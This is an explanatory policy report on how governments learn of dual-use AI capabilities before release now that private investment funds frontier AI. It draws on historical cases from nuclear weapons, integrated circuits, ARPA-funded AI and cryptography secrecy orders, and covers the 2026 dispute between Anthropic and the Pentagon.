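# Whether Governments Learn of Dual-Use AI Capabilities Before Release When Private Companies Fund the Research

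## What early knowledge of an AI capability means and who pays for frontier AI

A dual-use capability has both civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. The usual example in AI is finding software flaws, which helps engineers repair them and intruders exploit them. Governments want to know early when an AI system gains such a capability so that they can prepare defences, limit the system's spread or use it themselves. Officials once had a good chance of learning early about new military technology because the government had often paid for the research, but its share of all research spending has since fallen a long way. Private investors and customers now pay for most advanced AI, and governments have no automatic right to progress reports on work they did not commission.

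Suppose a company trains a model to be good at programming in general, because it wants to sell it to firms that write software. Nobody there intends to build a hacking tool. After training, staff ask the model to look for mistakes in a widely used program. It finds one that nobody has reported, then writes code that uses the mistake to take over a machine running the program. A handful of employees now know the model can do this, but the government whose hospitals and power stations run the program does not. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a similar case from April 2026, when the US company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had advanced hacking abilities.

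### The basic terms

The company in the example has built a frontier model, which is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable existing ones. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute in Washington, calls this a "moving relative benchmark". A model at the frontier this spring may be ordinary by next spring, which makes the term awkward to use in a rule.

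Training produces model weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them run the model, so a thief who copies the weights also gets the capability. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. It appeals to regulators because a company can estimate it in advance, before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

Safeguards are measures meant to keep a model from helping with harmful requests. They include training the model to refuse, filters that block certain questions or answers, and checks on who is using it. They do not necessarily remove the underlying capability. A model that refuses to write an attack may still be able to write one, so testers often ask for a version with its safeguards reduced or switched off.

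Internal use means the developer's own use of a model it has not released. Release means making the model available outside the company, either to a few chosen partners or to the public.

### Why the developer may not know either

Developers first train a general model to predict enormous amounts of text and program code, then train it further on tasks that a computer or a person can score, such as making a broken program pass its tests. The model can learn to break into computers even if none of those tasks involve doing so. A model that can follow what a program does already has much of what it needs to find the program's errors, and learning to exploit them may be a short step further.

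Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as training compute grows. Single abilities are much harder to forecast, and developers can't reliably identify them by inspecting the model's weights. So they run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do.

Test results depend heavily on the tester's effort, including how many attempts the model gets, which tools it has, and how good the instructions are. If the model breaks into the test machine, it has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester didn't find the right way to ask. A government told "we tested for this and found nothing" therefore can't be sure that the model lacks the ability.

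### The stages of a model's life

What an outsider could learn changes a good deal along the way.

1. The developer plans the model, choosing the data and the amount of compute. Outsiders can see chip orders, building sites and company accounts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. An official can work out from such data who is in a position to train or host a frontier model, but nobody yet knows what the model will do.

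2. The training run follows. For leading models it has lasted more than 100 days, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Developers can save copies along the way and test them. Outsiders get little, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, data or training time of several of their largest models. Epoch AI estimates training compute from the hardware and its use, or from the model's design and data. Where it has neither, it works backwards from test scores, which requires a model that somebody can already score.

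3. The developer tests the finished model internally. Unless someone tested a saved copy earlier, this is the first point at which anybody can know about the break-in ability. An outsider learns what the developer passes on, by choice or because a law or contract requires it, unless the developer also lets the outsider test.

4. Staff put the model to internal use, often on the company's own code and research. By default outsiders see none of it. The capability is real all the same, and a spy or a disloyal employee could already take the weights.

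5. Chosen partners get access, for instance security firms or large customers. They learn how the model performs on their own systems, which the developer may not know. What they can repeat to officials depends on the terms they accepted.

6. The developer releases the model to the public, and anybody can probe it, foreign intelligence services included. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, 45 came through an API, by Stanford HAI's count. An API is a connection over which customers send requests while the weights stay with the developer, who can watch for misuse and cut people off. Where a developer publishes the weights instead, users can strip out the safeguards and nobody can call the copies back.

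7. The model improves after release. The developer trains it further, and users connect it to better tools or find better ways to instruct it. An ability that earlier tests missed can turn up months later, and officials who rely on those tests then hold stale information.

The order can vary. Internal use can begin during testing, and officials may become involved at any point. The period from internal testing to public release matters most for early knowledge, because there is little to know before testing begins, and after release, rivals and criminals can find out too.

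### Being told, testing and acting

Saying that a government "knew" about a capability can mean that a company told officials about it, that officials tested the model, or that officials could do something about it. Any of these can be true without the others.

The easiest way for a government to learn of a capability is for the developer to report it, which takes only a phone call and can happen the day the developer finds it. But officials then know only what the developer looked for and chose to mention. Companies have reason to exaggerate an alarming capability, because it can be good advertising, and reason to understate it, because it can bring restrictions.

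Testing lets officials check the developer's claim and look for capabilities the developer never considered. It requires skilled staff, computing power, enough time and access to the model, preferably with safeguards off. An agency that tests only the public version may measure how often the model refuses and learn little about what it could do without safeguards.

Some government responses require no power over the company. If officials are told in enough detail which program has a flaw, they can get it repaired and warn the hospitals that run it. Delaying a release or keeping the model from foreign users requires either the developer's consent or legal authority, as well as enough time to act.

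OpenAI said that before it launched GPT-5.6 in June 2026, it had previewed its plans and the models' capabilities to the US government. Officials asked for a narrower start, and on June 26 the company opened the model only to a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. Officials can learn what the developer has found from such a preview, but it does not by itself give them access to test the model.

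Officials got their delay by asking for it. The Center for American Progress argues that the request carried an implicit threat, because the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models two weeks earlier. The Center is a critic of the policy and is inferring OpenAI's motives, but the timing makes the inference reasonable. It also suggests that a government's ability to act may depend as much on what it could do to a company as on any rule about the model.

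### What each side knows

A government with full access to a model would still lack the developer's knowledge of how it trained the model, which instructions produce the best work and how earlier versions behaved. Even a developer with the best testers in the industry would lack the secret government information needed to make sense of some test results.

Suppose a model finds a flaw in the software of an industrial controller. To the company, this is one bug among hundreds, but an intelligence agency may know that the same controller runs in a naval base, or that a foreign intelligence service has been exploiting the flaw for a year. The problem is worse with weapons. If a model answers a question about the design of a nuclear device, the company's staff may be unable to tell whether the answer is right, because the correct answer is classified and officials cannot simply share it with them.

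For such a test to work, either the state must bring its secret questions to the model, or company staff must get clearance to see them. A developer trying in good faith to report everything it knows can still leave out the one result that mattered, because its staff didn't recognize its importance.

### Who pays

Whoever pays for research can usually ask about it. A ministry that funds a laboratory can require reports and demonstrations in the contract. In frontier AI, the funders are mostly investors and, increasingly, the companies' own shareholders and customers.

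According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, or 92%. Academia produced one, and most of the rest were joint projects between companies and universities. The list is incomplete because Epoch AI selects the models by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or citations, and it would not include a secret government model. Industry's lead is large enough that these omissions hardly affect the general picture.

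Stanford HAI found that private investment in AI companies reached $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025, more than double the year before. The United States accounted for $285.9 billion and China for $12.4 billion. The Chinese figure excludes state-run investment funds, which put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, so the claim that private money pays for AI is much more accurate for the United States than for China.

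These sums are investments in companies and exclude what the largest technology firms spend out of their own earnings. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, added up the 2026 capital spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX and got as much as $828 billion, compared with the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence. That total covers all capital spending, including Amazon's warehouses, but data centres and chips are driving the growth. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counted more than $210 billion in capital spending by the first four companies in the third quarter alone, up 84% in a year. Epoch AI found that capital spending by those four and Oracle grew about 70% a year from 2023 to early 2026.

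Government research budgets are much smaller than industry's. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) lists a White House request of $2.8 billion for AI research across federal agencies in fiscal year 2026. Core AI programmes make up $1.83 billion of that, down from an estimated $2.36 billion the year before, and the rest is AI work within other fields such as robotics. The military's part of the core amount, including its research agency DARPA, is about $580 million. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses the federal AI testing body, has $48 million. The Council describes federal AI research as a deliberate complement to industry's work, and it could hardly compete with industry at these sums. OpenAI alone spent about $16.3 billion on computing in 2025, according to Stanford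 HAI, though that includes running its models as well as developing them.

Stanford HAI also made a broader count, searching federal grants and contracts for AI-related work, and found about $5.9 billion in 2024. This narrows the gap, but US private investment that year was still nearly nineteen times as much, at roughly $110 billion. Most of the public money, $5.05 billion, was in grants, chiefly from the health department and the National Science Foundation. Contracts and similar agreements, the spending most likely to bring officials into direct contact with suppliers, came to about $810 million, three quarters of it from the Defense Department.

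Military spending may soon change the comparison. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the Department of War, until recently called the Defense Department, requests $46 billion for "sovereign AI infrastructure", more than sixteen times the federal AI research request for 2026. MeriTalk, a trade publication, describes it as a multi-year effort. A further $2.4 billion would go to "AI-enabled deterrence", but the details are classified, so public totals don't fully show what the government is doing. Congress may grant less than requested. The $46 billion would mainly buy computing capacity, much of it government-owned, including regional centres to support training. The department would own far more AI hardware, but this would not let officials see an unreleased model on a private company's servers.

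## How public funding and military contracts gave governments early knowledge

The US government was the country's main research funder for much of the Cold War, and officials often learned about new military technologies through its contracts years before they reached the market. But they also missed some important inventions, including a few closely related to programmes they were funding.

### What officials learn from a research contract

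A laboratory that wants military money for a new kind of computer has to write a proposal, so officials learn about the idea before anybody has built anything. They also read the proposals they reject, and an official who handles enough proposals gets a fairly good picture of who is working on what.

When an agency funds a laboratory, one of its programme managers follows the work. ARPA (now DARPA), the Defense Department's agency for long-range research, gave these managers unusual freedom. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of federal support for computing, ARPA often chose managers who had done research in the fields they would fund, and they came to know those fields and their researchers very well. The agency's computing office also held annual meetings where the researchers it funded presented and debated their results. Managers at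 these meetings could hear about results before publication, and about failures that nobody would publish.

Most military research contracts relied more on paperwork. The contractor had to meet written specifications and report on progress, and officials could inspect and test the product before accepting it. This approach works best when officials know in advance what they want, but a manager with technical training is more likely to notice a useful result that nobody asked for.

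The contract can also determine who else learns about the work. For classified contracts, the Defense Department attaches a form listing what the contractor must keep secret, and staff who handle the secret parts need clearances. Officials have also tried to impose secrecy on privately funded work, notably in cryptography, where they had no contract to rely on.

Federal funding also gives the government rights to the results. Since the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, universities and companies can generally keep the patents on what they invent with federal money. In return, they must disclose each invention to the agency that paid, and the government gets a free licence to use it. SSTI's *Business R&D expenditures, 2008-2024* points to a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, in which some recipients described problems with this reporting. The military's rights to technical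 data, such as designs and test results, depend largely on who paid for the development. It can use the data freely if it funded the whole development, but can usually do much less with data that a company produced at its own expense.

### The atomic bomb project

The US government knew nearly everything about the first atomic bombs because it paid for practically all of the work. But the first warning came from scientists it had not hired to study the question. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, which the physicist Leo Szilard had helped write, telling President Roosevelt that a bomb might be possible. Roosevelt set up a committee, which made its first grant early in 1940: $6,000 for materials to test whether a chain reaction would work.

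The Manhattan Project had cost about $2 billion by the end of 1945. The Army took charge of it in 1942, controlled the sites, and decided who could enter them. When Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first controlled nuclear chain reaction on December 2, 1942, the head of the laboratory telephoned a senior official in the government's wartime research organisation the same day. The chemical company DuPont built the plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and left the patents to the government.

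Few people in government shared this knowledge. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on April 25, 1945, almost two weeks after he became president, and most members of Congress had voted for the money without knowing its purpose. So "the government knew" can mean that a few dozen officials knew. After the war Congress stopped relying on contracts alone. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about the design of nuclear weapons secret, regardless of who had produced it or paid for it.

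The US government had a similar but weaker hold on early computing. The National Research Council estimates that the government funded about three quarters of the computer field in the 1950s. Even at IBM, federal contracts supported more than half of research and development in that decade, and still about 35% in 1963. An Army laboratory published surveys in 1957, 1959 and 1961 that listed every electronic stored-program computer in use in the country. A similar list of frontier models today would miss those that developers use internally and have not announced.

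### Integrated circuits

An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one piece of semiconductor. The US military badly wanted smaller electronics in the 1950s, and the Army, Navy and Air Force each funded a different way to make them. The Army spent $26 million on its "micromodule" programme between 1957 and 1963. But *Anteing Up* (Slomovic, 1988), a RAND Corporation paper on the government's role in microelectronics, explains that the integrated circuit fitted none of these programmes.

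Jack Kilby, an engineer at Texas Instruments, demonstrated the first working integrated circuit in the late summer of 1958. He had no government funding, though he knew the government was interested. The company showed the device to the public in March 1959. The Air Force then gave Texas Instruments a $1.15 million contract to design and make circuits, but continued its own rival programme.

Officials had missed the invention, but they soon learned about it as customers. Early circuits sold for many times the price of the separate parts they replaced, as the Computer History Museum's *Aerospace systems are the first applications for ICs in computers* notes, so they made sense mainly where low weight and power use were important. NASA chose them for the prototype of the Apollo guidance computer in 1962, and the Air Force chose them for the Minuteman II missile soon after. According to figures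 in History of Computer Communications' *The Integrated Circuit*, the federal government bought all $4 million worth of integrated circuits shipped in 1962. Its share was 85% in 1964, 53% in 1966 and 37% in 1968. These figures cover all federal purchases, including NASA's, so the military's share was smaller.

The government bought far more circuits over those six years, and its purchases rose to $115 million. But its share of the market fell, so it mattered less to manufacturers.

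The early purchases let officials learn about the circuits before others did, because three years passed between the public announcement and the first few million dollars of sales. During that time, factories had to learn how to make the circuits, and almost nobody else could afford them. Software doesn't allow this kind of delay, since a company can offer a finished AI model to millions of people on the same day.

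Most of the research money for integrated circuits was private even then. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor put total research spending at about $100 million, growing out of an initial $2 million from the government. Noyce had worked out how to manufacture the circuits, but he also sold to the military and had reason to speak well of its influence. If he was roughly right, an agency that read only the reports on its own contracts would have seen a small part of the work.

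The military's position got worse as the civilian market grew. According to Slomovic, the federal share of all semiconductor shipments fell from 48% in 1960 to 12% in 1977. Commercial firms lost interest in military orders, which called for radiation-resistant chips, special reliability checks and parts that would stay available for decades. In 1979 the Defense Department started its own programme for very fast chips because it was having trouble staying at the leading edge. The programme's cost rose from about $200 million to nearly $1 billion by 1988.

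### ARPA, computing and AI

The Eisenhower administration created ARPA in 1958 to prevent surprises like Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union had launched the year before. In 1962 ARPA opened a computing office, whose yearly budget grew from $9 million to $23 million by 1970. The office's best-known early project, Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, received $25 million between 1963 and 1970 to develop ways for many people to share one computer. About a third of the project's annual budget went to AI.

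AI began as a field without the government, at a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College funded by a $7,500 Rockefeller Foundation grant and by companies that paid their own researchers. But the National Research Council found that ARPA provided most of the US support for AI research from the 1960s through the 1990s. An official who wanted to know what AI could do could ask a handful of colleagues who funded the work at the main laboratories and often knew the researchers.

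Oversight became more formal after 1969, when ARPA gave AI its own budget line, which the agency's managers had to defend to the Pentagon and Congress. That same year, Congress restricted military research to work with a direct military use. The main AI laboratories kept most of their funding, but ARPA asked them for more interim reports and more tangible results. Officials probably got better answers to the questions they were already asking, but they had less reason to fund work with no clear use yet, which is more likely to produce surprises.

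Government funding and testing did not prevent a dispute over the results of a 1970s speech recognition programme. In 1971 ARPA committed $3 million a year for five years to systems that could understand continuous speech. Its advisers set a target of 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people. At the end of the programme, Carnegie Mellon University's HARPY system came closest to the target and may have beaten it. But nobody had worked out the details of the tests at the start, and researchers and managers argued over whether the result counted. ARPA dropped its planned five-year follow-on.

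HARPY drew on an earlier system by James and Janet Baker, graduate students at Carnegie Mellon. While most of their colleagues tried to give the computer rules of English and knowledge about the speaker, the Bakers used statistics, such as the probability that two or three words would follow one another. Today's language models also start from predicting text, though with vastly more data and a different kind of mathematics. ARPA had funded a distant ancestor of these models and seen it outperform its competitors, but stopped funding the work. IBM hired the Bakers and continued to work on speech recognition.

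The agency learned from the quarrel. When it returned to speech recognition in 1984, its managers agreed on the evaluation methods with researchers beforehand. It then held yearly evaluations with the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology), using common test material. AT&T, Cambridge University and a French laboratory took part alongside the government's contractors. This respected test let officials compare systems they had not funded, but only those whose makers chose to enter.

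The new speech work belonged to the Strategic Computing Program, which DARPA announced in 1983, committing $1 billion over ten years. The agency wanted to advance chips, computer designs and AI together, and it set three military goals to drive the research: an assistant for fighter pilots, a driverless land vehicle and a system to help the Navy manage air battles. About 60% of the money went to industry. Federal spending on AI research, including the programme, rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988, and DARPA supplied about two thirds of the 1988 total.

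Contractors struggled to meet the milestones, partly because the AI did not work well enough and partly because it was hard to build into larger systems. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, puts the spending at more than $1 billion between 1983 and 1993, before the programme collapsed. The funding did give DARPA useful knowledge, since a funder who follows the milestones can learn that a technology is behind schedule while the companies selling it are still optimistic. But much of the effort went into expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. They work very differently from today's frontier models, so watching them closely would have given little warning of what came later.

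### The falling federal share and the turn to commercial products

The federal government funded 67% of US research and development in 1964, the highest share on record, and 18% in 2022. These figures come from *Long-Term Trends Show Decline in Federally Funded R&D* (2025) by NCSES, the federal statistics office for science and engineering. Its latest estimate, for 2024, is about 19%, or $148 billion of $792 billion in 2017 dollars.

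Federal research spending nearly doubled after inflation between 1964 and 2024, while business spending grew roughly sixteenfold. The change in where the federal money goes may matter more for early knowledge. Companies carried out about 57% of federally funded research in 1964. By 2024 their share had fallen to 19%, according to the tables in NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, and the amount had fallen from about $45 billion to $28 billion in 2017 dollars. Officials now have less contract research, measured in dollars, through which to follow work inside companies.

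The gap between business and federal funding is even wider in AI. US businesses spent $65 billion on AI research and development in 2023, according to the National Science Board's *The State of U.S. Science and Engineering 2026* (2026). The White House requested less than a twentieth of that for AI research across all federal agencies in fiscal year 2026.

By the 1990s the Pentagon had decided to adapt to the commercial market. In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry told the armed services to stop writing their own detailed specifications where a commercial standard would do. The same year, Congress passed the Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act, which required agencies to prefer products already on the market, a duty that Mondaq's *Commercial-Item Contractors Take Note* calls a commercial-item mandate. There was a good case for these changes because military electronics had fallen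 behind civilian ones, and the special requirements were one reason commercial firms stayed away.

Those requirements had also given agencies information. Under the purchasing rules that followed, an agency buying a commercial product would normally rely on the seller's own quality checks. It would license software on much the same terms as other customers and get only the technical data the seller usually gave them. A buyer of office software needs little more, but these rules are less suitable for a product that can find unknown flaws in a power station's software.

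### Conditions attached to research grants

Governments can also attach rules to their funding, but those rules tend to cover only the institutions that receive it. For example, a US federal policy that took effect in 2015 required federally funded universities and other institutions to review experiments with 15 especially dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as experiments that might make a disease spread more easily. If the work could be misused, the institution had to notify the government and agree on a plan to reduce the risk. An institution that broke the rules could lose its federal funding.

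An institution that took federal money for life science research had to apply the policy to its privately funded experiments on the listed agents as well. But the policy didn't cover a company that took no such money, even if it did the same experiment. Separate laws required anyone holding the most dangerous pathogens to register with the government, whoever paid for the work. Officials could therefore know that a private laboratory had a pathogen without knowing what it planned to do with it.

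A grant condition of this kind would have little influence on the largest AI developers, which can forgo federal research grants much more easily than universities can.

### The Pentagon as a customer for finished models

The Pentagon does not fund the development of frontier models, so it has tried to become a good customer of the companies that build them. In July 2025 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, a month after a similar agreement with OpenAI. The companies already had models on the market, which the military wanted to adapt to its own work.

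On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth set out the terms for future purchases in the *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The strategy calls for the military to have the latest models "within 30 days of public release" and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The unclassified text does not request access before release, although some of the department's AI projects are described in classified annexes.

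Giving government users access to a model within a month of its public release would be much faster than before. Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on its cloud service for top-secret government work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). But foreign intelligence services would also have had access to the model during that month.

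Hegseth's main worry in the document is delay, which he considers a greater risk than using models whose behaviour doesn't fully match what people intend. He lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles, and creates a board that can waive any requirement not set by law. The benchmarks he orders for new purchases are for "model objectivity", meaning freedom from ideological slant, and the unclassified strategy has no equivalent order to measure hacking or weapons-related abilities. He also calls for "any lawful use" language in all of the department's contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers could no longer forbid lawful uses.

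### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was then the supplier with the most experience of secret work, as the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified government networks. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarises the company's account in a court filing. Anthropic says the department began using its model Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy for government customers, and in September 2025 insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". The company says it gave up all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

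After the talks broke down, President Trump and Hegseth announced on social media on February 27, 2026, that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. In early March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two procurement laws. The department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in work for the department, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

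The Pentagon's power over Anthropic went beyond its own spending. The company's contract was worth $200 million, but its executives said that the Pentagon's designation could cost it billions in business. According to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), no US company had publicly received this label before, under laws meant to protect military systems from enemy sabotage.

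Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the results differed. A federal judge in California blocked one on March 26, finding that the Pentagon appeared to have retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. The court set that designation aside on August 27. The law behind it covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the court concluded that a supplier openly enforcing its contract's limits did not qualify.

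The federal appeals court in Washington considered the other law, which is worded more broadly and covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In April the court refused to suspend the designation during the case, and on September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude, within the meaning of the law, by training it not to do certain things. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but they held that motive made no difference.

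On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider. It argues that the majority has turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. This worry seems fair, since nearly every software maker decides what its product will not do. On November 18, the administration urged the court to deny the request, saying the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

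The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about what a customer can know about a model. Government lawyers said that Anthropic's restrictions left the Pentagon unsure how it could use Claude and might disable military systems during an operation. Anthropic says the military could rely on it. Inspecting the model's weights would not resolve the disagreement. If the department had commissioned the model, it could have put its requirements into the contract before training and had its own staff follow the work. Because it bought a finished product, it had to test the model, trust the supplier or find another supplier.

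### What a buyer learns that a tester does not

A buyer sees how a model performs in ordinary work over many months. According to the Department of War, more than 1.6 million Pentagon personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service, in its first six months and entered tens of millions of prompts. These totals show only that the service is popular. The records of use cover more kinds of tasks than any testing team could try, and if someone studies them, they can show which jobs the model does well, where it makes mistakes and when its refusals hinder work.

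An intelligence analyst using a model on a classified network can also ask it about a foreign weapon and compare the answer with what the government already knows, without telling the developer which answers were right. A testing body can do the same if it has the necessary clearances and a secure copy of the model, but a military customer with a classified installation does this as part of normal use.

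The buyer also learns about the supplier. During its negotiations with Anthropic, the Pentagon learned which uses the company would refuse to allow under pressure and which limits it would drop. A tester who gets a model with its safeguards switched off may learn more about what the model can do, but may learn nothing about how the company will behave as a wartime supplier.

Everyday use is less likely to reveal dangerous capabilities. Most of those 1.6 million people were presumably trying to get a job done, and few would spend a week trying to make the model break into a water plant, as a capability evaluation would. The military has specialists who could run such tests on a model it has bought, but under the January strategy they might get the model only after its public release.

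A buyer can also lose its access. The designation required the Pentagon to give up Claude and the knowledge it gained from using it, though other federal agencies could keep working with Anthropic. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* cites two sources who said that the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using the company's newest model despite the designation.

Purchase contracts could give governments earlier knowledge if officials asked for it. In 1955 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ordered a supercomputer that did not yet exist, through a competition that required bidders to use transistors instead of vacuum tubes. The laboratory could learn from the bids what companies believed they could build. The Pentagon could similarly require briefings on unreleased models in its AI contracts, though a company with enough other customers might decline.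 A Senate bill would use military purchasing more narrowly, to get the Pentagon's large AI suppliers to report incidents.

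## How governments dealt with privately developed cryptography

Cryptography, the making of codes and ciphers, is the closest earlier case of a military capability that developed outside military control. Until the 1970s, governments were its only heavy users. Then banks and other businesses began to move money and records by computer, and university researchers took an interest in protecting them. The research alarmed the NSA, which protects the US government's communications and breaks other countries' codes. Its officials feared that publishing the work would help foreign governments adopt ciphers the agency couldn't read, or expose weaknesses in American ones. The agency had no contracts with most of the researchers, so it needed other ways to learn about their work and slow its spread.

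### Public-key cryptography

In a traditional cipher, the sender and the receiver share a secret key, which they must exchange safely beforehand. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, argued in a secret paper that two people could communicate secretly without this exchange. Ellis had no practical method, but Clifford Cocks, a GCHQ mathematician, found one in 1973, and a colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found another soon after. GCHQ kept this work secret until 1997.

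Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea in 1976, along with a method much like Williamson's. Suppose two people openly agree on the numbers 23 and 5. The first picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends the remainder, 8. The second does the same with the secret number 15 and sends 19. The first then raises 19 to the power 6, the second raises 8 to the power 15, and both get a remainder of 2 after dividing by 23. This remainder is their shared key, which neither has sent. An eavesdropper would have to work out one of the secret powers, which is easy here but impractical when the numbers are hundreds of digits long.

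In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a second method, now called RSA, which is essentially the same as Cocks's. Each user multiplies two large prime numbers and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to encrypt a message, but reading the message requires the two primes, and nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from a large product.

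The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, told Congress in 1980 that none of the outside researchers' ideas had been new to the government. According to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), Inman said the agency's staff worried more about what those researchers might achieve ten years later. The NSA could therefore understand a new result as soon as it read one, but it could hardly tell the researchers that it already had their ideas, because that was secret too. An internal NSA history conceded that Diffie and Hellman had worked without classified material, although the agency considered their technique classified.

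### The 1977 warning and the grant reviews

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium with several papers on cryptography. He warned that the speakers might need export licences, because US law treated cryptography as a munition and foreigners could learn about it from the papers. A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own.

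The IEEE went ahead, and the government did nothing. Still, Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that faculty members presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally. In May 1978, Justice Department lawyers advised the president's science adviser that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required scientists to get permission before publishing their own cryptographic ideas. The lawyers thought a narrower review before publication might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and procedural safeguards. The department did not publish this opinion, and it became public only when a House subcommittee released it in 1980.

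NSA officials also tried to learn about research when scientists applied for money. In April 1977 two of them visited the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds civilian research, and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control over all cryptographic work. The NSF's lawyers had looked for such a law two years earlier and found none. The NSF agreed to send the NSA any grant proposals on cryptography for technical comment, but refused to reject a proposal on the NSA's advice if the reasons were secret. These reviews let the NSA see what a scientist planned before the work began, much earlier than it could have learned of it from a patent office or a journal.

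In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman that it would not fund parts of his proposal. The next day Inman called to say that the NSA wanted to fund the work. Adleman refused because he worried about what would happen if the agency classified his results. The NSF approved the grant that December, but it asked Adleman to submit any potentially classifiable results and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing. When Rivest's grant came up, MIT objected that this condition was unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA at the same time as to other experts.

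### The Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 gave officials a stronger power, but only over people who applied for patents. Cleared staff at the Patent Office compare each application with lists of sensitive technologies from defence agencies and show possible matches to the agencies concerned. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office has to issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. In 1980 an inventor who deliberately broke an order faced up to two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.

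A Patent Office notice in the Federal Register (2025) lists three types of secrecy orders. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* explains that the mildest mainly prevent export and allow other disclosure for legitimate business purposes, while the strictest require secure storage and forbid all disclosure. Inventors can ask for compensation, but the House Committee on Government Operations found that the Defense Department had received only 29 claims since 1945 and had denied ten of them.

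According to the committee, in fiscal year 1979 the Patent Office received 107,409 applications, showed 4,829 to defence agencies, and issued 243 secrecy orders. Of the applications under those orders, 200 had arrived already marked as classified, usually because they came from the government or its contractors. The agencies therefore saw many more inventions than they suppressed, and the government already knew about most of those they suppressed.

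George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, devised a way to protect computer data, and a university foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. The Patent Office issued a secrecy order in April 1978. By then, the department secretary might already have sent copies of Davida's technical report to anyone who asked. The Patent Office lifted the order in June, after protests from the university and wide press coverage. Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency, called the order a bureaucratic error, since the material had already appeared in print.

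At about that time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order against Carl Nicolai and his fellow inventors of a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios. The agency's own reviewers disagreed over whether the device was a threat, and Inman decided to err on the side of secrecy. The Patent Office lifted the order in October 1978, and the inventors got their patent in 1980. Afterwards, the NSA required a board of senior staff to agree before it asked for an order.

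The system remains in use, with 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. Agencies obtained 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before, but the NSA obtained only two of them. None of the new orders applied to private inventors, compared with 25 the year before.

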